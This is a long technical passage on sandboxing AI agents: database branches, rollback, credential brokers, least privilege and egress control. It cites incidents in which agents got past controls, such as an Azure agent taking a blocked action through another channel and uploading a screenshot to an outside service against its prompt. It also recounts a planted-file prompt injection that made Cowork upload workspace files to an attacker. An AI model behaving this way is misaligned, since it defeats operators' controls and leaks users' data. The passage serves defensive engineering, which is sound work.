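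None of these saved states is the firm's production state. If 60 customers sign up over the weekend, Friday's snapshot still contains only the original 50,000, and the billing program does not read it. Saving the snapshot does not publish the merges, and restoring it does not undo anything in the live database. The firm still has to promote the approved list, after checking that no weekend change has made a merge wrong. A database branch starts from live data but goes out of date in the same way.

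Mounted storage can give an agent in a sandbox direct access to production data. A developer can make a remote storage service such as Amazon S3 appear as a folder inside the sandbox. OpenAI's snapshots leave out mounted storage. If the folder contains the firm's live invoices and the agent has permission to delete them, any deletion affects production immediately, and restoring the snapshot will not recover the invoices. OpenAI advises developers to mount only what the agent should read or write. A firm that wants to keep the sandbox separate from production should mount a copy or make the live folder read-only.

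### Azure SRE Agent: one virtual machine per agent

After the GitHub incident and others like it, Microsoft split Azure SRE Agent in two. The agent's reasoning and the harness stay in a trusted environment. Each agent has its own microVM, a small virtual machine with a stripped-down operating system, where generated code and tools run. A narrow programming interface connects the two sides.

The agent can freely inspect files, start processes and install software inside its virtual machine. The harness, which creates the machine, supplies the agent's tools and applies policy, does not share the machine's filesystem, so the agent can no longer read the harness's source and copy the login procedure. Credentials also stay outside the machine.

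The split did not close every way around the controls. Microsoft reports that it recently fixed a case in which an agent could still take an action blocked in one tool by using another channel that bypassed the checks. The company does not say how often its agents got around controls before and after the split. Its account is therefore good evidence that the shared machine was unsafe, but weaker evidence of how well the new design works.

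Another Microsoft article, *Where the agent decides, and where the tools actually run*, qualifies the rule that the harness belongs outside the sandbox. It describes a sample application in which a fixed program decides the order of the steps and has no access to a command line. The program sends one-off calculations to a container that the platform deletes afterwards, and longer work to a microVM that it can suspend and resume. For the microVM, the program can choose only from five commands that people have written in advance, one of which starts an agent inside the microVM with its own command line. It is therefore acceptable to run an agent's whole loop inside a sandbox, provided that an outer program the agent cannot reach controls what goes in and comes out.

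Anthropic has tried both arrangements in Cowork, an agent for general office work that runs on the user's computer. It first put the entire loop inside a virtual machine. No process outside the machine could exempt a command from the sandbox, so neither a planted instruction nor a tired user could bring about an exemption. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork did not work at all. Anthropic then moved the loop outside and left code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help find the fault. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the generated code can use.

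Running an agent's control loop outside the sandbox is riskier when the loop can also turn the sandbox off. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox determines whether to apply it to each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive planted instruction or a careless approval can lead this process to run a command without the sandbox.

A harness that runs outside the sandbox may also read files that an attacker has prepared. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three such vulnerabilities in Claude Code. In the simplest, a downloaded code repository included a settings file containing a command. Claude Code read the file at startup and ran the command before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now reads such settings only after the user has agreed to trust the folder.

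### What a sandbox shares with its host

Programs depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, use the network and start other programs. The main technical difference between types of sandbox is whether the agent's code uses the same kernel as the host, the computer on which the sandbox runs. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) classifies sandboxes largely on this basis. Another type relies on the protections in a programming language's runtime, but it is less relevant here.

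An operating-system sandbox runs the code directly on the host, and the host's kernel blocks anything the sandbox's policy doesn't allow. Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux for this, which let Anthropic greatly reduce permission prompts. The code can read files and can write inside the workspace, but has no network access by default. In the PocketOS case, a sandbox with these settings might still have let the agent read the token, but would have blocked the request that used it.

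A container gives the code its own files and list of processes but still uses the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let the code escape. The chat product claude.ai runs Claude's code in containers protected by gVisor. *Caging the Agents* (2026) explains that gVisor is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program and intercepts each of the code's requests before it reaches the host.

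A virtual machine runs its own kernel on hardware simulated by a program called a hypervisor. Code that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host. Cowork's virtual machine has its own files and processes, and it can access only two parts of the user's computer, the chosen workspace folder and Claude's settings folder.

Anthropic's three products compare as follows.

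| Product | Type of isolation | What it shares with the host | What an error can damage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Container with gVisor | The host's kernel, behind gVisor | Temporary files on Anthropic's servers | Starting a container; no lasting workspace |
| Claude Code | Operating-system sandbox | The host's kernel and files, under a policy | The user's workspace | The user has to understand commands |
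| Cowork | Virtual machine | Hardware and mounted folders | The mounted folders | Starting a whole virtual machine |

Anthropic bases the choice partly on who the user is. A developer can usually judge a command that Claude Code asks to run, but an office worker using Cowork should not have to judge commands, so Cowork needs a boundary that is always on.

Even strong isolation does not protect a folder that the user has deliberately shared. An agent inside Cowork's virtual machine can ruin everything in the workspace folder if it has permission to write there. Users can therefore mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The last option protects the firm's invoices from deletion, but a script with write permission might still overwrite them. Anthropic also warns that the software has to follow links, such as Windows junctions, to their real destination before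 checking whether access is allowed.

Connectors, the programs that link Claude to other software, can also give the agent access to production. Anthropic moved Cowork's local connectors out of the virtual machine, partly because some have to work with databases and other programs on the host. If an administrator enables a connector that can write to the live customer database, the agent can change production data however well the virtual machine is isolated.

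Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs, but whether a policy-based sandbox such as Seatbelt is weaker than a virtual machine depends on the type of attack. In Anthropic's experience, gVisor and the hypervisors have been dependable, and the failures have been in its own software around them. Many firms will probably reduce their risk more by reviewing mounted folders, connectors and home-made components than by switching from containers to virtual machines.

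Coding agents vary widely in how they isolate the commands they run. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. Five ran commands in Docker containers, one used the operating system's own sandbox, and three ran them directly in the user's command line with no isolation.

### What isolation costs

Preparing a sandbox can take far longer than the work done inside it. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container that needed three common Python packages and had nothing stored on the host beforehand. It was ready after 17.4 seconds. Downloading and unpacking the layer that held the packages took 15.0 seconds, while starting the container and loading the packages took 2.1. The full 17.4 seconds is about 350 times the running time of the 50-millisecond Python script that *Sandlock* (2026) gives as an example of an agent's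 work.

An operator cannot avoid the delay just by preparing packages in advance, because in 30.8 per cent of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues studied, the agent needed new packages after its first step. They propose keeping a small set of snapshots with different packages already loaded in memory, unlike OpenAI's snapshots, which contain an agent's files. In their tests, restoring a snapshot with a single package took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. *Sandlock* instead uses an operating-system sandbox intended to start in under 10 milliseconds.

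Isolation can also slow the code once it is running. In the healthcare deployment that *Caging the Agents* describes, gVisor made sequential file reads 20 to 40 per cent slower and added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the slowdown. It would be more noticeable in a task that reads large files for hours.

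Lost usefulness is harder to measure. The containers in claude.ai are safe partly because they can't access the user's files and keep no workspace between sessions, but these limits also rule out much of what people want from an agent. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents, and only 26 ran their agents in a sandbox. Of the 33 who had ever used one, eight had trouble with network connections, eight complained of having to set everything up again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files. Prasakis recruited respondents through personal and university contacts and treats the results as informal. A third of the respondents worked in security, so sandbox use among developers in general may be lower.

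Making a sandbox more convenient often means giving the agent more access. SideKernel, the sandbox Prasakis built in response to the survey, automatically shares the current folder with the agent. This removes a common annoyance but also lets the agent destroy anything in the folder, a risk Prasakis accepts.

The remaining drawback is that the isolation that contains Claude also keeps security software from monitoring it. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which checks the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. When Anthropic offered Cowork to businesses, their security teams asked why this software could not show them what the agent was doing. The software runs on the host, where the whole virtual machine appears as a single process, and it cannot inspect the activity inside.

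Anthropic lets administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring. It advises companies building something similar to discuss this limit early with customers' security teams. Help Net Security reports that Managed Agents can send its log of tool calls and results to a company's existing monitoring tools. However, such a log does not show everything a script does while it runs. A company could put monitoring software inside the virtual machine, but the agent's code might then be able to interfere with it, as it could with the harness on Microsoft's shared machine.

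## Giving the agent a copy of live data to work on

To merge customer records in a sandbox, an agent needs data from the firm, which can supply anything from invented records to a complete, editable copy of the live database. Data closer to the original reveals more of the agent's mistakes before promotion, but it also exposes more private information to the agent's code. How far the data falls out of date depends largely on how easily the firm can replace it.

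### From invented records to full copies

Synthetic data is the safest choice. A program generates, say, 50,000 fictitious customers in tables with the same columns as the real ones. If some of these records lack a phone number, a script that expects one in every record will fail visibly. The firm also knows the right answers, which it doesn't for real customers. For example, it can plant 400 duplicates and 20 pairs of relatives who share a name and address, then count how many relatives the script merges. However, the test includes only the complications that the generator's author thought of, so a script that would merge a father and son with the same name passes if the data contains no such pair.

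Synthetic records expose nobody if the generator uses only the table definitions, though a generator trained on live records may reproduce some of them. Synthetic records also stay valid until the tables or the firm's rules change. The agent can write and test its script on them, but it needs real records to produce the list of merges, because synthetic ones cannot show which of the firm's customers are duplicates.

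A masked extract contains some real records with the sensitive details removed or replaced. The ISO guidance recommends masking for test data, but in this task masking hides the details the agent has to compare. One common method replaces each value with a code, using the same code whenever the value recurs. Identical names still match, but "Catherine Lee" and "Katherine Lee" get unrelated codes, so the agent can no longer tell that they may be one person. The father and son get identical codes, so they look like a single customer unless the extract keeps their dates of birth. An extract can also hide errors by leaving out tables. If it has the 800 flagged records but no orders, the firm will not find out that the script leaves orders without an owner.

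Masking reduces the exposure of private data but does not eliminate it. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working under a rule that allows only totals. The agent asks for a department's total travel expenses, then for the same total without one employee. Both answers comply with the rule, but subtracting the second from the first reveals what that employee spent. A firm that masks names should also check what an agent could work out from the remaining postcodes, dates and amounts. A masked extract goes out of date like any copy of real records, and it takes longer to refresh because someone has to review the masking whenever the tables change.

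A full copy reveals errors caused by odd records nobody would have invented, or by the amount of data, such as a script that handles 800 records in seconds but stalls on 50,000. It also exposes every customer's data, and may contain stored passwords or a queue of unsent emails that a program started in the sandbox would deliver to real people. The firm should clear the tables that hold these passwords and emails before the agent begins. The copy starts to go out of date as soon as copying begins, and if copying a large database takes all night, the agent may spend most of the week working on old data.

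A snapshot records the whole database at one instant, and a branch is a version the agent can change that starts from such a state. Both contain everything in a full copy, so they reveal the same errors and expose the same people's data. But they share unchanged data with the original, so they are usually quick to create and take up little extra storage. The firm can therefore make a new branch for every task, and a branch made a minute ago matches the live database more closely than last Sunday's full copy. However, a branch receives no live traffic, so the firm can't use it to see what happens when a customer changes address while the merges are running.

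### How copy-on-write works

Branches save space through a technique called copy-on-write. The details vary between systems, but a simple version works like this:

1. The database stores its records in blocks. To create a branch, the system writes a new set of pointers to the existing blocks and copies no customer records.
2. When the agent reads a record, the system follows the branch's pointer to the shared block.
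3. When the agent changes a record, the system copies that block, makes the change in the copy and redirects the branch's pointer to it. The live database keeps using the original.
4. When the live database changes a block, the system keeps the old version for as long as the branch needs it.
5. When the firm discards the branch, the system deletes the branch's pointers and its private blocks.

The firm's merges touch 800 of its 50,000 records, so about 1.6 per cent of the table is new, before storage overhead.

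The system copies whole blocks, so the overhead can be much larger than the change. Suppose each block holds 40 records and the 800 records are scattered at random. The chance that a block contains none of them is about 0.984⁴⁰, or 52 per cent, so the system copies the other 48 per cent of the blocks. With blocks eight times as large, it copies more than 99 per cent. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) gives block sizes of 4 to 64 kilobytes for systems that work at this level and warns of the same effect. The extra copying matters for a very large table or a thousand branches, but hardly at all for one small customer table.

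Xata and TigerData, two hosted database services, copy blocks in the storage beneath the database software. Neon, another hosting service, records every change in a log. A branch marks the point in the log where its history diverges, and Neon rebuilds a page of data on request by replaying the relevant entries. Neon has to keep old log entries while any branch depends on them, so a forgotten branch can take up more and more storage.

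Dolt, a database modelled on the version-control program Git, arranges its data in a tree and labels each part with a hash, a short code computed from the contents. Unchanged parts have the same hash in both versions, so Dolt can find the differences quickly. This helps with the third of the firm's five steps, extracting the proposed change. Of the production systems Ang and colleagues compared, only Dolt fully supports both listing differences and merging a branch back. Neon supports neither, so its customers need a separate program to compare the data. That program should run outside the sandbox, because the agent's own list of changes may leave something out.

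Some systems can also bring an old branch up to date. In *Zeta-Lite*, a preview of a closed-source database that runs in a web browser, a branch is little more than a timestamp in a shared log (Zhang, 2026). A "rebase" command moves the branch's starting point forward to the latest state of the main database. That would bring in the firm's customers who signed up after the agent began, but the firm would still have to recheck the merges.

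Databases have long had a simpler way to undo unfinished work. A transaction is a group of changes that takes effect together or not at all, and a program can cancel it before it completes. But Ang and colleagues point out that a long transaction forces the database to keep old versions of its data, and that it cannot hold several alternatives side by side for comparison. The agent would also be connected to the firm's live database, where it could make its changes permanent with a single command.

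Version 18 of PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, added a fast way to clone a database. It needs a filesystem that supports copy-on-write, and every user has to disconnect from the source database while the clone is made, so cloning a live database would interrupt service. The clone also sits in the same PostgreSQL installation as the source, so the agent's copy would run on the same server as production.

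### Why agents create so many branches

Human developers typically keep a few branches for days or weeks. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that at Neon, agents created 20 times more branches and performed 50 times more rollbacks than people did. If both figures use the same baseline, agents rolled back about two and a half times as often per branch as people did.

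These numbers are weak evidence. They appear in one sentence, with no counts, no time period and no explanation of whether the comparison is per user, per task or across the whole service. If Neon had many more agents than people as users, the totals could differ this much even if agents and people worked the same way.

The pattern is plausible, though, because an agent can easily try several solutions and keep the best one. Liu and colleagues tested two small language models on questions that required database queries, and the success rate rose by 14 to 70 per cent as the models made more attempts. Those attempts only read data. When an attempt changes data, the next one needs a clean starting point. The firm's agent might test three matching rules, one that compares names and addresses, one that adds phone numbers and one that adds dates of birth. With a separate branch for each rule, it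 can compare the results, keep the best branch and discard the others.

A more systematic method is Monte Carlo tree search, in which the agent repeatedly picks a promising state, tries a change from there, scores the result and uses the score to choose where to look next. Ang and colleagues cite a result in which this kind of search raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 3.4 to 30.6 per cent. The search can require thousands of branches for one task, some of which last only milliseconds.

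### BranchBench: a test of databases under this load

*BranchBench* measures whether current databases can cope with such use. It does not run any language models. Instead, worker threads carry out scripted steps that imitate five kinds of agent work:

- developing software, where each step changes the structure of the database and runs tests;
- reproducing a failure, by replaying past transactions to find the one that caused an error;
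- cleaning data, which is the closest to the firm's task;
- Monte Carlo tree search;
- simulation, where 1,000 workers each play out one possible future on a separate branch.

In each step, a worker creates a branch, changes it, runs queries to evaluate the result and sometimes deletes it. Some workloads also include queries that compare data across branches. The test database represents a wholesale business with five warehouses. Ang and colleagues gave every system two hours per workload, and the table lists what each one completed.

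| System | Software development (100 steps) | Failure reproduction (10 steps) | Data cleaning (200 steps) | Tree search (1,000 steps) | Simulation (1,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolt | All | All | All | 170 | Failed; count unknown |
| Neon | 25 | All | 26 | 33 | 348 |
| TigerData | Part | All | 16 | Part | Failed |
| PostgreSQL 18 clones | Failed | All | Failed | Failed | All |
| PostgreSQL transactions | Failed | All | Failed | Failed | All |
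| Xata | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

No system completed all five, though Neon and Dolt came closest to supporting the full range of work. Neon gives every active branch its own computing resources, so queries stay fast, but its cloud service allowed only 20 active branches at once. Creating a branch in Neon took 25 times as long as in Dolt, and switching between branches took up to 1,500 times as long. Dolt runs all its branches in one process and creates them almost instantly, but its reads became up to 4,000 times slower than Neon's as branches and changes accumulated.

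Some of these failures are weak evidence about the underlying designs. Xata's staff disabled the researchers' access during the tests, and undocumented request limits stopped several of TigerData's runs. Neon's times include network delays, since the researchers used its hosted service but ran Dolt on their own server. The storage comparison is even less reliable. Neon appeared to use 43 times as much extra space as Dolt for software development (4.0 gigabytes against 93.1 megabytes), but the two had completed different numbers of steps, and Neon updated its storage figures only once an hour. Ang and colleagues advise readers to treat the storage figures as rough orders of magnitude.

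The results are more encouraging than the table suggests for a firm that wants only one to three branches. When only one branch was in use, adding idle branches to Neon or Dolt did not slow its reads. The limits matter more when a firm runs a large search or many agents at once. Nobody else used the database during the tests, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much a thousand busy branches would slow down the live system whose storage they share.

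### Data can leave a branch

*Agentic Data Environments*, by an overlapping group of researchers at Columbia University, distinguishes two kinds of safety. State safety means an agent's experiments do not corrupt the data everyone else relies on. Data safety means information goes only where it should. Ang and colleagues argue that branching provides state safety but not data safety.

The firm's agent could leak customer data even if it made no wrong merges. While working on a branch, it might send 800 customers' details to a free address service on the web to check some addresses. If the firm discarded the branch a second later, the live database would be intact, but the service would still have the details. An attacker would likewise keep the details if an instruction planted in a customer's notes field led the agent to send them.

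Ordinary access permissions do not solve this, because the agent needs to read the addresses to do its work. Ang and colleagues propose data flow control, which sets rules for how information may be derived and where it may go. In their example, a tax agent copies receipts into a table of business expenses. The rules can require every expense to come from a real receipt and prevent the agent from claiming more than half the cost of a meal. The database adds each rule to the query, so the query cannot bypass it. The researchers measured almost no slowdown on a standard set of queries across five database engines.

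The researchers also tested whether language models could enforce a simple policy. They gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 the policy, a query and its first 100 results, and asked whether the query broke the policy. Over 13 queries, the models achieved an F1 score of only 0.4, where 1 would mean that they caught every violation and raised no false alarms. The test was small and newer models may do better, but relying on a model's judgement would still not guarantee that the policy is enforced.

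The database can enforce these rules only while the data is inside it. Once the agent loads addresses into a Python program, writes them to a file or includes them in a prompt, something else has to track them. Ang and colleagues describe such tracking as a research goal, so the firm cannot yet buy a complete solution. For now, it can give the agent less private data and restrict which network addresses the sandbox can contact.

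### Returning files to an earlier state

A database branch does not cover everything that an agent changes. The firm's agent also writes scripts, installs packages and saves lists of merges as files. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, applies the idea of a transaction to these files. If S(t) is the state of the files before command C, and Δ(C) is the change that the command makes, then:

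- S(t+1) = S(t) + Δ(C) if the command succeeds
- S(t+1) = S(t) if the command fails

A policy program blocks commands that it recognises as destructive, such as one that erases the whole disk, and lets harmless ones, such as listing files, run directly. Before running any other command, the sandbox copies the agent's working folder. If the command reports a failure, the sandbox restores the folder from the copy; otherwise it deletes the copy.

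Yan tested this on a 250-megabyte Python project with a very small language model of about 26 million parameters. There were 20 attempts in each of four categories: harmless commands, destructive commands, commands that failed partway and valid changes. The sandbox handled all 80 correctly, but so few attempts cannot rule out a substantial failure rate. Even if the 20 destructive commands were a random sample of those an agent might try, the true failure rate for such commands could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

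Yan also understates the time overhead, giving it as 14.5 per cent. Installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of about 39 per cent. Copying the folder took most of the extra 1.82 seconds, so the delay would be longer for a larger project.

A more serious limit is how the sandbox defines failure. It relies on the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, which is zero if the program reports no error. A script that wrongly merges the father's record with the son's still runs to the end and returns zero, so the sandbox treats the merge as a success and deletes the copy that could have reversed it. Yan's method suits half-finished installations and crashed scripts, but it does not catch mistakes of judgement.

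Claude Code keeps its restore points for longer. Anthropic's *File checkpointing* explains that the software backs up a file before one of the agent's editing tools changes it, and that each prompt from the user marks a point to which the user can return. The user can therefore reverse a change that ran without error but turned out to be wrong. However, Anthropic warns that these checkpoints do not track changes made by shell commands, the typed instructions that an agent uses to run scripts and manage files. In the Windows junctions case, a script deleted the files, so checkpoints of this kind would not in general have restored them.

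A sandbox can avoid that gap by tracking the whole filesystem. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this with copy-on-write. At each checkpoint, the system freezes the current layer of files and adds an empty, writable layer on top, which collects every later change, whichever tool makes it. To roll back, the system switches to an earlier set of layers. The method uses few resources because agents change so little at a time. In the coding tasks the researchers measured, one step changed on average about 0.005 per cent of the file data.

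Restoring only the files can leave the sandbox inconsistent, because running programs keep information in memory. For example, a Python program may have loaded the agent's list of 400 merges. If the firm then restores the files to a point when the list had 250 entries, the program still holds all 400 and can write them back to disk. Database connections can cause a similar problem. Ang and colleagues note that if a system branches the database but not the program using it, the program may continue with an outdated description of the tables.

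*DeltaBox* therefore saves memory and files together. The system spends 10.83 milliseconds on a checkpoint, while the agent is waiting for the language model, and a rollback takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. Restoring a plain copy of the files, restarting the agent and repeating its earlier actions took 14.2 seconds, only 4 per cent of which was spent copying files. These are the developers' own measurements on coding tasks, but they suggest that an agent can save a checkpoint at almost every step without much delay.

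### Calls that have already left the sandbox

Even a perfect restoration of the sandbox's files and memory cannot undo effects outside it. Suppose the firm's script emails each customer after merging their records, and nobody disabled this for the test. The script sends 30 emails and crashes. Rolling back the sandbox restores the files but does not recall the emails. It also erases the script's record of having sent them, so when the agent runs the script again, those customers receive a second email. Yan acknowledges that restoring files cannot take back a request already sent over the web.

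*Nexus* (2026) demonstrates the problem with a six-stage task in which each stage changed an outside service. The researchers stopped the agent's process after the service had completed the third stage but before the agent had recorded it. Without a journal of completed work, the restarted agent repeated all three stages, which produced 18 duplicate changes over six runs. Every run still ended with the correct output, so a check of the final result would have missed the duplicates.

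*ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found none that ensures a call to an outside tool takes effect exactly once. A journal alone is not enough because, like the session log in Managed Agents, it cannot show whether an unrecorded call went through. In *Nexus*, the cautious version of the journal paused in such cases and left the decision to whoever had started the task. If each request carried a fixed identifier, the service receiving it could recognise a repeated request and return the earlier receipt instead of acting again.

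## Limiting what the sandbox can reach

Restoring a sandbox cannot undo requests that have already left it, so a firm has to limit in advance which requests can leave and what they can do when they arrive. What they can do depends largely on the passwords and tokens inside the sandbox. A sandbox that holds a production key is not really separate from production. The password in the invented firm's settings file and PocketOS's forgotten token were both keys of this kind.

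Programs often receive keys as environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts, so checking only settings files can miss them. Microsoft points out that code running on the same machine as the harness could often obtain the platform's keys by reading a single file. Some keys give access to more than a database. Anthropic says that in the first version of Managed Agents, an attacker who obtained the tokens could have started new sessions without restrictions and given them work.

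### Data, operations, destinations and time

The invented firm's merge agent does most of its work on a copy of the customer records. Suppose it also needs software packages, any orders the flagged customers have placed since the firm made the copy, and somewhere to submit its list of merges. Under least privilege, the firm limits four things rather than giving the agent a permanent key to the whole customer system, as an administrator in a hurry might.

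| What the firm limits | Convenient setting | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data | All 50,000 customers | Orders of the 800 flagged customers |
| Operations | Read, change and delete | Read orders and submit one list of merges |
| Network destinations | The whole internet | The package store, the order service and the promotion service |
| Duration | Until someone cancels the key | Two hours |

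The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, written by six agencies, similarly advises giving an agent access to only the resources and operations it needs, and only for as long as it needs them. It also recommends that organisations replace permanent keys with ones that expire when the job ends.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, recommends that a firm worried about an agent deleting the production database remove the delete action from the agent's tools. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026) adds that an agent with access to an engineer's browser or command line could still delete the database that way. The firm therefore also has to deny the agent delete permission in the database itself.

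A time limit on a key mainly helps against theft. An outsider who finds a 90-day key in a month-old log could still use it, whereas a ten-minute key would have expired. A time limit does little against a fast mistake such as the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

One grant can combine several of these limits. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, gives the example of an agent that may read three named tables for ten minutes. He writes for Cloudflare, which sells network security, and proposes that somebody define a template once for each kind of task. When a run starts, software works out its permissions:

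permissions of the run = what the template allows ∩ what the person who started it may do ∩ what the data's owners allow

The symbol ∩ means the run gets only the permissions found in all three sets. If an employee who may not see orders starts the merge task, the run cannot read orders either, even though the template allows it. The firm needs one template per kind of task, so a thousand runs of the merge task require no extra rules.

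The firm also has to check these permissions at every request. In one of the six agencies' scenarios, a customer support agent receives broad access at start-up and keeps it without further checks. An attacker who takes over a scheduling component can then use the agent to reach account functions, and from there the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Deciding how narrow a template should be is harder than enforcing it, and administrators tend to grant too much to avoid complaints. Silverlock suggests reviewing the record of past runs. The software proposes removing a permission if many successful runs never used it, and adding one if a refusal keeps causing legitimate work to fail. A person has to judge both kinds of proposal, since an unused permission may be for a rare emergency and an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. Approved changes apply only to later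 runs.

### How a credential broker works

Even a tightly limited agent has to prove its identity to the services it uses. A credential broker supplies the proof without putting a usable key in the sandbox. Microsoft built one for Azure SRE Agent after moving the harness out of the agent's virtual machine. If the firm used the same design, its agent would save a matching script to a branch of the firm's GitHub repository in the following steps.

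1. The agent runs `git push`, the ordinary command for sending code to a repository. Microsoft did not have to rewrite Git or its other tools.
2. Git asks for a login in its usual way and receives a handle, a string that takes the place of a key but is useless by itself.
3. Git sends its request with the handle attached. The request has to go through a proxy, a server outside the sandbox that relays the sandbox's traffic.
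4. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to the tool call in progress, that the request is going to the repository authorised for that call, that it performs the approved operation (here, a push to one branch) and that nobody has used the handle before.
5. If the request passes, the proxy replaces the handle with a real, short-lived key and sends the request to GitHub.
6. Once the request is complete, the handle stops working.

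The real key never enters the sandbox's files or memory, the model's context or the logs. An attacker who tricks the agent into revealing the handle gains nothing. If the agent tries the handle on another repository, the proxy rejects the request. The proxy also renews keys, so an expired GitHub token no longer gives the agent a reason or a way to build its own login.

The broker does not evaluate the script itself, so the push still passes all four checks if the script merges the father's and son's records.

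The checks also have to cover the whole request. Silverlock describes DPoP, an existing standard that ties a token to a second key held by the harness, so a thief cannot use the token alone. DPoP's proof covers the type of request and the address but not the contents. If the firm relied on it for promotion, a program could obtain clearance for a list of 388 merges and then send 400 to the same address. Silverlock proposes fixing the complete request before checking it and then sending exactly that version.

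### Anthropic's vault and proxy

In Managed Agents, Anthropic keeps the login tokens for most outside services away from Claude by storing them in a vault outside the sandbox. Claude calls a tool through a proxy, which receives a token identifying the session, fetches the matching login token from the vault and makes the call. The harness never receives the login token either.

For Git, the service uses the repository's access token to copy the code while setting up the sandbox, then configures the copy so that later pushes and pulls work without Claude handling the token. Anthropic does not explain where the token is stored afterwards. In an ordinary Git set-up, a token written into a repository's address ends up in a plain settings file that any script in the folder can read, so a firm copying this pattern should check whether its token is stored there.

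Microsoft's handle works for one request, whereas Anthropic's session token can be used for many tool calls, and Anthropic's description of the vault does not mention a separate check on each operation. If the vault holds a credential for both reading and cancelling orders, Claude could cancel orders through the proxy without seeing the credential, unless the tool offered no way to cancel them. Microsoft's proxy would refuse a cancellation during a call approved only for reading. A firm with a vault therefore still has to limit what the stored credentials, and the tools that use them, can do.

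Microsoft's design is stricter, but someone must define the permitted destination and operation for every kind of call. Both designs put many keys behind one piece of software, so a flaw in that software could expose far more than a single sandbox.

### Why a narrow key is not enough

A firm could avoid building a broker by giving the sandbox a key that permits only what the task requires. Anthropic calls this an obvious mitigation, but objects that it relies on an assumption about what Claude cannot do with a limited key. That assumption may become false as the model improves.

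Clinton describes a similar case involving one of Anthropic's own agents, which helped engineers respond to security incidents. The agent could read production logs that contained no personal data, write Slack messages, and draft documents. It could not edit or delete anything or contact outside services. The worst outcome the security team could think of was a few mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a restricted Slack channel.

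In November 2025, the team moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause of a fault before the responsible engineer had arrived. It then used Slack to request a fix from another agent that could write code. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production.

The agent's permissions had not changed, but its permission to write in Slack had always let it give work to any agent that took requests there. In the loss model, R has to include whatever an agent can get other agents to do. A firm that lists each agent's permissions separately will miss such combinations.

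Clinton concludes that organisations should limit an agent's access rather than rely on what they believe today's model can't do. His example also shows the value of narrow permissions, because the agent could not change production directly and the fix still had to pass a reviewer. It makes sense to narrow a key's permissions and also to keep the key out of the sandbox, as Microsoft does.

A related idea is to let the agent decide less for itself. OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of common security flaws, worked with more than 100 experts to publish a list of the ten most critical risks of agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* attributes the principle of "least agency" to OWASP. Under this principle, an agent gets only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Clinton uses the phrase more loosely to mean granting the narrowest capability that will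 complete the task.

The invented firm could apply least agency by having a fixed program compare the 400 pairs and send only the unclear ones to a language model, which would return "same person", "different people" or "unsure". The model could still be wrong, but it could not run a script or write to another agent. However, it also could not detect a flaw in the matching rule and write a better one, which may be what the firm wanted an agent to do.

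### An allowed address allows everything behind it

Private data can leave a sandbox even if the sandbox contains no keys. In one early test, Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images. It found a free text-recognition service on the public internet, uploaded the screenshot and read the result. Its prompt prohibited this, but the network didn't block the request. If the screenshot had shown a customer's data, a company that Microsoft had never vetted would have had a copy.

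Egress control limits which outside addresses and functions the sandbox can reach. Microsoft now blocks all outgoing traffic by default and lets the agent reach only approved destinations. It enforces this outside the virtual machine, so the agent can attempt an upload to an unapproved destination but cannot complete it.

A sandbox limited to a list of approved addresses can still leak data, as Anthropic found with Cowork. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's API, so that address was on the list. An outside report showed that an attacker could place a file in the user's workspace containing hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was approved.

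Anthropic now treats approving a domain as granting access to every function that the sandbox can reach through it. If the invented firm approves GitHub so that its agent can download code, it may also give the agent a place to publish customer records. A simple address filter can't distinguish these uses, because an encrypted connection usually reveals where a request is going but not what it does. Silverlock notes that the network can enforce finer rules only if the traffic passes through a trusted point that decrypts it.

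Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a proxy that inspects requests to its interface and passes only those carrying the session token issued to that virtual machine. The proxy therefore rejects requests that use an attacker's key, even though the address is correct. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot tell Cowork's requests apart from those sent by other customers' programs. This placement may be a weakness, because only two of the six main isolation mechanisms Anthropic counts in Cowork would keep working if the agent gained full control of the virtual machine, and a proxy running inside it is unlikely to be one of them.

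A credential broker alone would not have stopped the leak, because it protects the firm's keys and the attacker supplied the key used in this case. The proxy also has to refuse any key that it did not issue or insert.

The Cowork attacker received the data at Anthropic's own domain, which undercuts Clinton's argument that an attacker has nowhere to receive data if an agent can contact only domains the organisation has approved. Approved lists are still valuable because they rule out most of the internet, but a firm also has to check which functions each address offers and whose accounts those functions can reach.

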